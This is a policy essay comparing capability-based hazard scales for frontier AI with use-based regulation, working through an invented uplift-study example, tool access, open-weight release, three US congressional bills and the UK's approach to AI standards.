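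The same reasoning applies to many attacks by AI agents. In *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, McKinney and Python (2026) point out that long-standing cybersecurity practices already exist for security breaches that may feel new because AI is involved. A hospital that keeps its software up to date is harder to hack, whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent.

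Specialist regulators also know what to measure. A medical regulator would check whether patients make better decisions with a chatbot than without one. In the British trial, those with a chatbot did not make better decisions, and a capability level could not have shown that.

A scale based on capability can rate the more reliable of two models as more hazardous. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models to summarise 100,000 patient records. The less capable model would make serious mistakes in 5,000 summaries and the more capable one in 1,000, yet the more capable one might have the higher hazard level because it is also better at hacking. Such a scale can also miss discrimination. A simple program that ranks job applicants by postcode could reject people unfairly without having any ability relevant to weapons.

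The weak point of this case is that product rules reach only people who sell or openly use a product, so they would miss someone who secretly used AI to make a nerve agent. The rules also leave gaps between fields, such as medical advice from a general chatbot.

### Where the disagreement lies

The two cases mostly concern different harms, so they conflict less than they seem to. Few people expect a hazard level to prevent unfair hiring or a hospital regulator to prevent a terrorist attack. Narayanan and Kapoor object to relying on the model itself as the main defence, but even they want experts to keep probing models for dangerous abilities, as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

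Much of the dispute is about how well other defences work once someone has misused a model. An email provider can block a new phishing trick for all its customers within hours, but people would fall ill for months before a vaccine against a new pathogen was ready. The argument for safeguards at the developer is stronger when the other defences are slower.

Cyberattacks fall in between. A software company may fix a flaw within days, but many of its customers take months to install the fix, and some hospital equipment never gets it. Defenders can also use a capable model to find flaws before criminals do. The same hacking ability could therefore deserve a high level today and a lower one in three years if defenders have repaired the most important systems, or a higher one if they have fallen behind. Nuclear categories don't have this problem, because plutonium's radioactivity doesn't depend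 on how well people have prepared for it.

### Combining the two

The systems that inspired the hazard scale are based on both ability and use. A microbe's risk group describes the microbe, while the biosafety level also takes into account what the laboratory does with it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* also combines the two. Besides the hazard levels, it calls for separate, use-based standards for AI in high-risk military and intelligence missions. These would be modelled on the standards for weapons systems, with documented risk assessments and independent tests before deployment.

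Another way to combine them is to give each organisation duties for the part it controls. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, an October 2026 policy paper on cybersecurity, proposes that governments require developers, companies that host models, companies that build products on them, and users to secure their own systems.

Under a combined regime for hospitals, the model's safety level might determine how well its developer had to protect the weights and prevent the model from helping with weapons. A medical standard would require the hospital's supplier to test how often nurses using the finished product chose a wrong dose. Each company could do its own job without information that only the other has.

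The two sets of rules would still cause problems where they meet. A filter for dangerous biology could block the hospital's own infection specialists, so the developer would need a way to verify them and give them access. If the supplier added tools that made the model more dangerous, someone would have to test it again.

A hospital might also misread the scale. The lowest hazard level would mean only that a model has little ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks or to escape human control, so a model that performs very poorly would easily qualify. If officials called the scale a "safety level", some buyers would take a level 1 model to be the safest choice for patients.

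### Assigning a level to one model

Suppose the agencies published the following scale, which is invented. They would apply it separately to each kind of danger.

| Level | What the model can do | Required safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help no more than a search engine | Ordinary computer security |
| 2 | Save time for people who already have the skills | Monitoring for misuse |
| 3 | Enable people without the skills to do severe damage | Filters tested by outsiders, identity checks for risky uses, strong protection of the weights |
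| 4 | Do severe damage with almost no human help | All of the above, isolation during development, official approval before release |

A developer tests a new chatbot in two uplift studies. In the first, 14 of 20 students with no hacking experience break into a realistic practice network using the chatbot's instructions, compared with 2 of 20 who have only a search engine, so the chatbot reaches level 3 for cyberattacks. In the second, a much larger study of biology tasks, people with the chatbot do no better than people without it, so it stays at level 1 for biology.

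The developer now has to decide how these results apply to the whole model. Adding them, as nuclear engineers add materials, makes no sense without a common unit of harm. Averaging them gives level 2, which would remove the strong protections where they are needed. Using the highest level everywhere is safe, but the developer would have to filter biology questions that pose no special danger, and students would get needless refusals.

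The level that applies should depend on the safeguard. Filters can match the model's level in each subject, so this model needs strict filters only for hacking. Protection of the weights has to match the model's highest level in any subject, because anyone who steals the weights gets all of the model's capabilities.

Next, another company connects the model to software tools. Suppose a break-in takes five steps, and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. If it has one attempt at each step, its chance of completing the break-in is

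0.6⁵ ≈ 8%

With a command line, the model can see that a step has failed and try once more. If the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, the chance for each step rises to 1 − 0.4² = 84%, and the chance for the whole break-in to

0.84⁵ ≈ 42%

The model can also now carry out the attack itself instead of telling a student what to type. That could put it at level 4 for cyberattacks, even though its weights have not changed. Its biology level might stay the same, unless the tools included specialised protein-design software or an account with a laboratory that takes orders online.

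Regulators could make the developer test the model with the best tools available and assign level 4 from the start, but then people who only chat with it would face restrictions meant for agents. They could instead require whoever adds the tools to test the model again. That is fairer, but thousands of companies add tools to models, and many couldn't run a hacking evaluation.

Finally, suppose the developer publishes the weights. The model's abilities don't change, but nearly every safeguard in the table depends on the developer running the model on its own computers. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters, monitoring or identity checks, and can train it further until it stops refusing. The biology result also becomes less reassuring, because someone could train the model on biology data that the developer left out. If a better set of tools appeared a year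 later, the developer couldn't recall the copies.

A scale therefore needs a separate rule for publishing weights. For example, it could allow publication only if a model stays at level 2 or below after testers have removed its refusals, trained it further and given it good tools. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treats irreversible release as a separate problem and discusses stronger safeguards for it. Restricting publication would have drawbacks, since researchers and small companies rely on models they can run and modify themselves. It would also achieve little if an equally capable model were already available to download from another country.

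Some proposed scales start from a system's general traits rather than from particular dangers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against uncontrolled AI, wanted lawmakers to hold AI companies to binding safety rules, as they do in other industries whose failures can cause great damage. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, described tiers based on how many of three traits a system combines: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Under these tiers, connecting the chatbot to tools would matter because it made the system more autonomous, even before anyone had tested whether it could complete a break-in. The approach is simpler to apply, but it could put a harmless office assistant in the same tier as a capable hacking agent.

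### OpenAI's limits without numbers

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on AI development at successive capability thresholds. In October, it had argued that governments should agree on safeguards immediately and strengthen the rules as capabilities evolve, and promised concrete proposals for pacing development.

Staged limits would let developers and governments check the safeguards at one threshold and learn from the experience before anyone reached the next. But OpenAI gave no number for any threshold, so a company can support such limits without knowing whether they would affect the model it is training now, and no one can accuse a competitor of exceeding them.

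Someone would also have to choose what to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist favours perplexity, which can be calculated precisely but measures how well a model predicts text. A limit on perplexity would slow all kinds of progress equally, whether or not they made a model more dangerous. The levels in the hazard-scale proposal would refer to recognisable dangers but would be harder to measure.

### Three bills in the US Congress

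By early December, Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI before it. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Schiff | Trahan |
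| Main requirement | Models must meet government safety standards | Models need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the closest to the hazard-scale proposal, because the government would set the standards and place its own evaluators inside companies. The evaluators would test models before internal use and before release. The act is also the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

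The draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. CAISI would need a precise measure to enforce this. METR's time horizons have such wide margins of error that they couldn't show whether a developer had kept to a limit of, say, one doubling a year. The draft also allows limits on inputs to development such as computing power, which would be easier to check.

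Timing is the draft's biggest weakness, according to Hashim and colleagues. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow in that time by a factor of

2^(18 ÷ 3.6) = 2⁵ = 32

A standard based on the models of December 2026 could be out of date before it took effect. The same trend gives a factor of about three over the six-month deadline in the hazard-scale proposal. This is one reason to accept a less thorough first version.

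The White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, so the auditors will start work before the government has published any safety levels for them to apply.

### Who should decide

Most of the American proposals would take the decision about standards away from companies. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate to let the government set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards", in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition also wanted compulsory independent audits, because companies can narrow or withdraw access they grant voluntarily.

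In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for a federal law. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes them, and Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes the role federal testing would play.

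Whether federal law should override state rules is a separate dispute. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal law would help consumers and industry only if it replaced the states' rules, since a patchwork is costly and confusing. The coalition behind the September letter wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and none of the three bills overrides stronger state laws. The patchwork Londono describes would be a practical problem for a hazard scale. If California counted the hacking chatbot as level 4 because someone might add tools, while the federal government counted it as level 3, the developer would need two sets of safeguards for one model. States could reasonably require more protection at a given level, but they would lose much of the benefit of a common scale if they defined the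 levels differently.

The evidence for setting levels is spread among many organisations. Government laboratories have classified knowledge about nuclear weapons that most companies can't use in their tests. Health agencies know which steps in making a pathogen amateurs usually fail at. Companies have the models, the test results and the records of attempted misuse. A government that set the levels without the companies' data could easily set them too high or too low, but if it relied entirely on that data, the companies would be influencing their own limits.

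### The UK's two approaches

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models for three years. It plans to work with developers on best-practice methods, which could later inform formal technical standards, but says it isn't trying to impose requirements on them. The plan follows the prime minister's commitment on 22 September to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems.

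This approach lets engineers find out what works before anyone makes it compulsory, much as biologists improved their cabinets and filters by studying infections. But it depends on the developers' cooperation, because AISI would have no power to make a company adopt a practice it thought too expensive.

*Guardrails for growth*, a parliamentary committee report published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in how Britain deals with AI risks. The first is the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks. Others concern safety evidence before release, independent checks of companies' claims, and legal powers to examine models and to stop them. The committee can't change the law itself, but the government normally replies to such reports within two months.

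The order of the levels makes sense for a hazard scale, but the boundary between levels 2 and 3 depends on how much additional danger people will accept from a model without strong protections. AISI could measure how much a model helps a novice hacker, but a minister or Parliament would have to decide how much help to allow.
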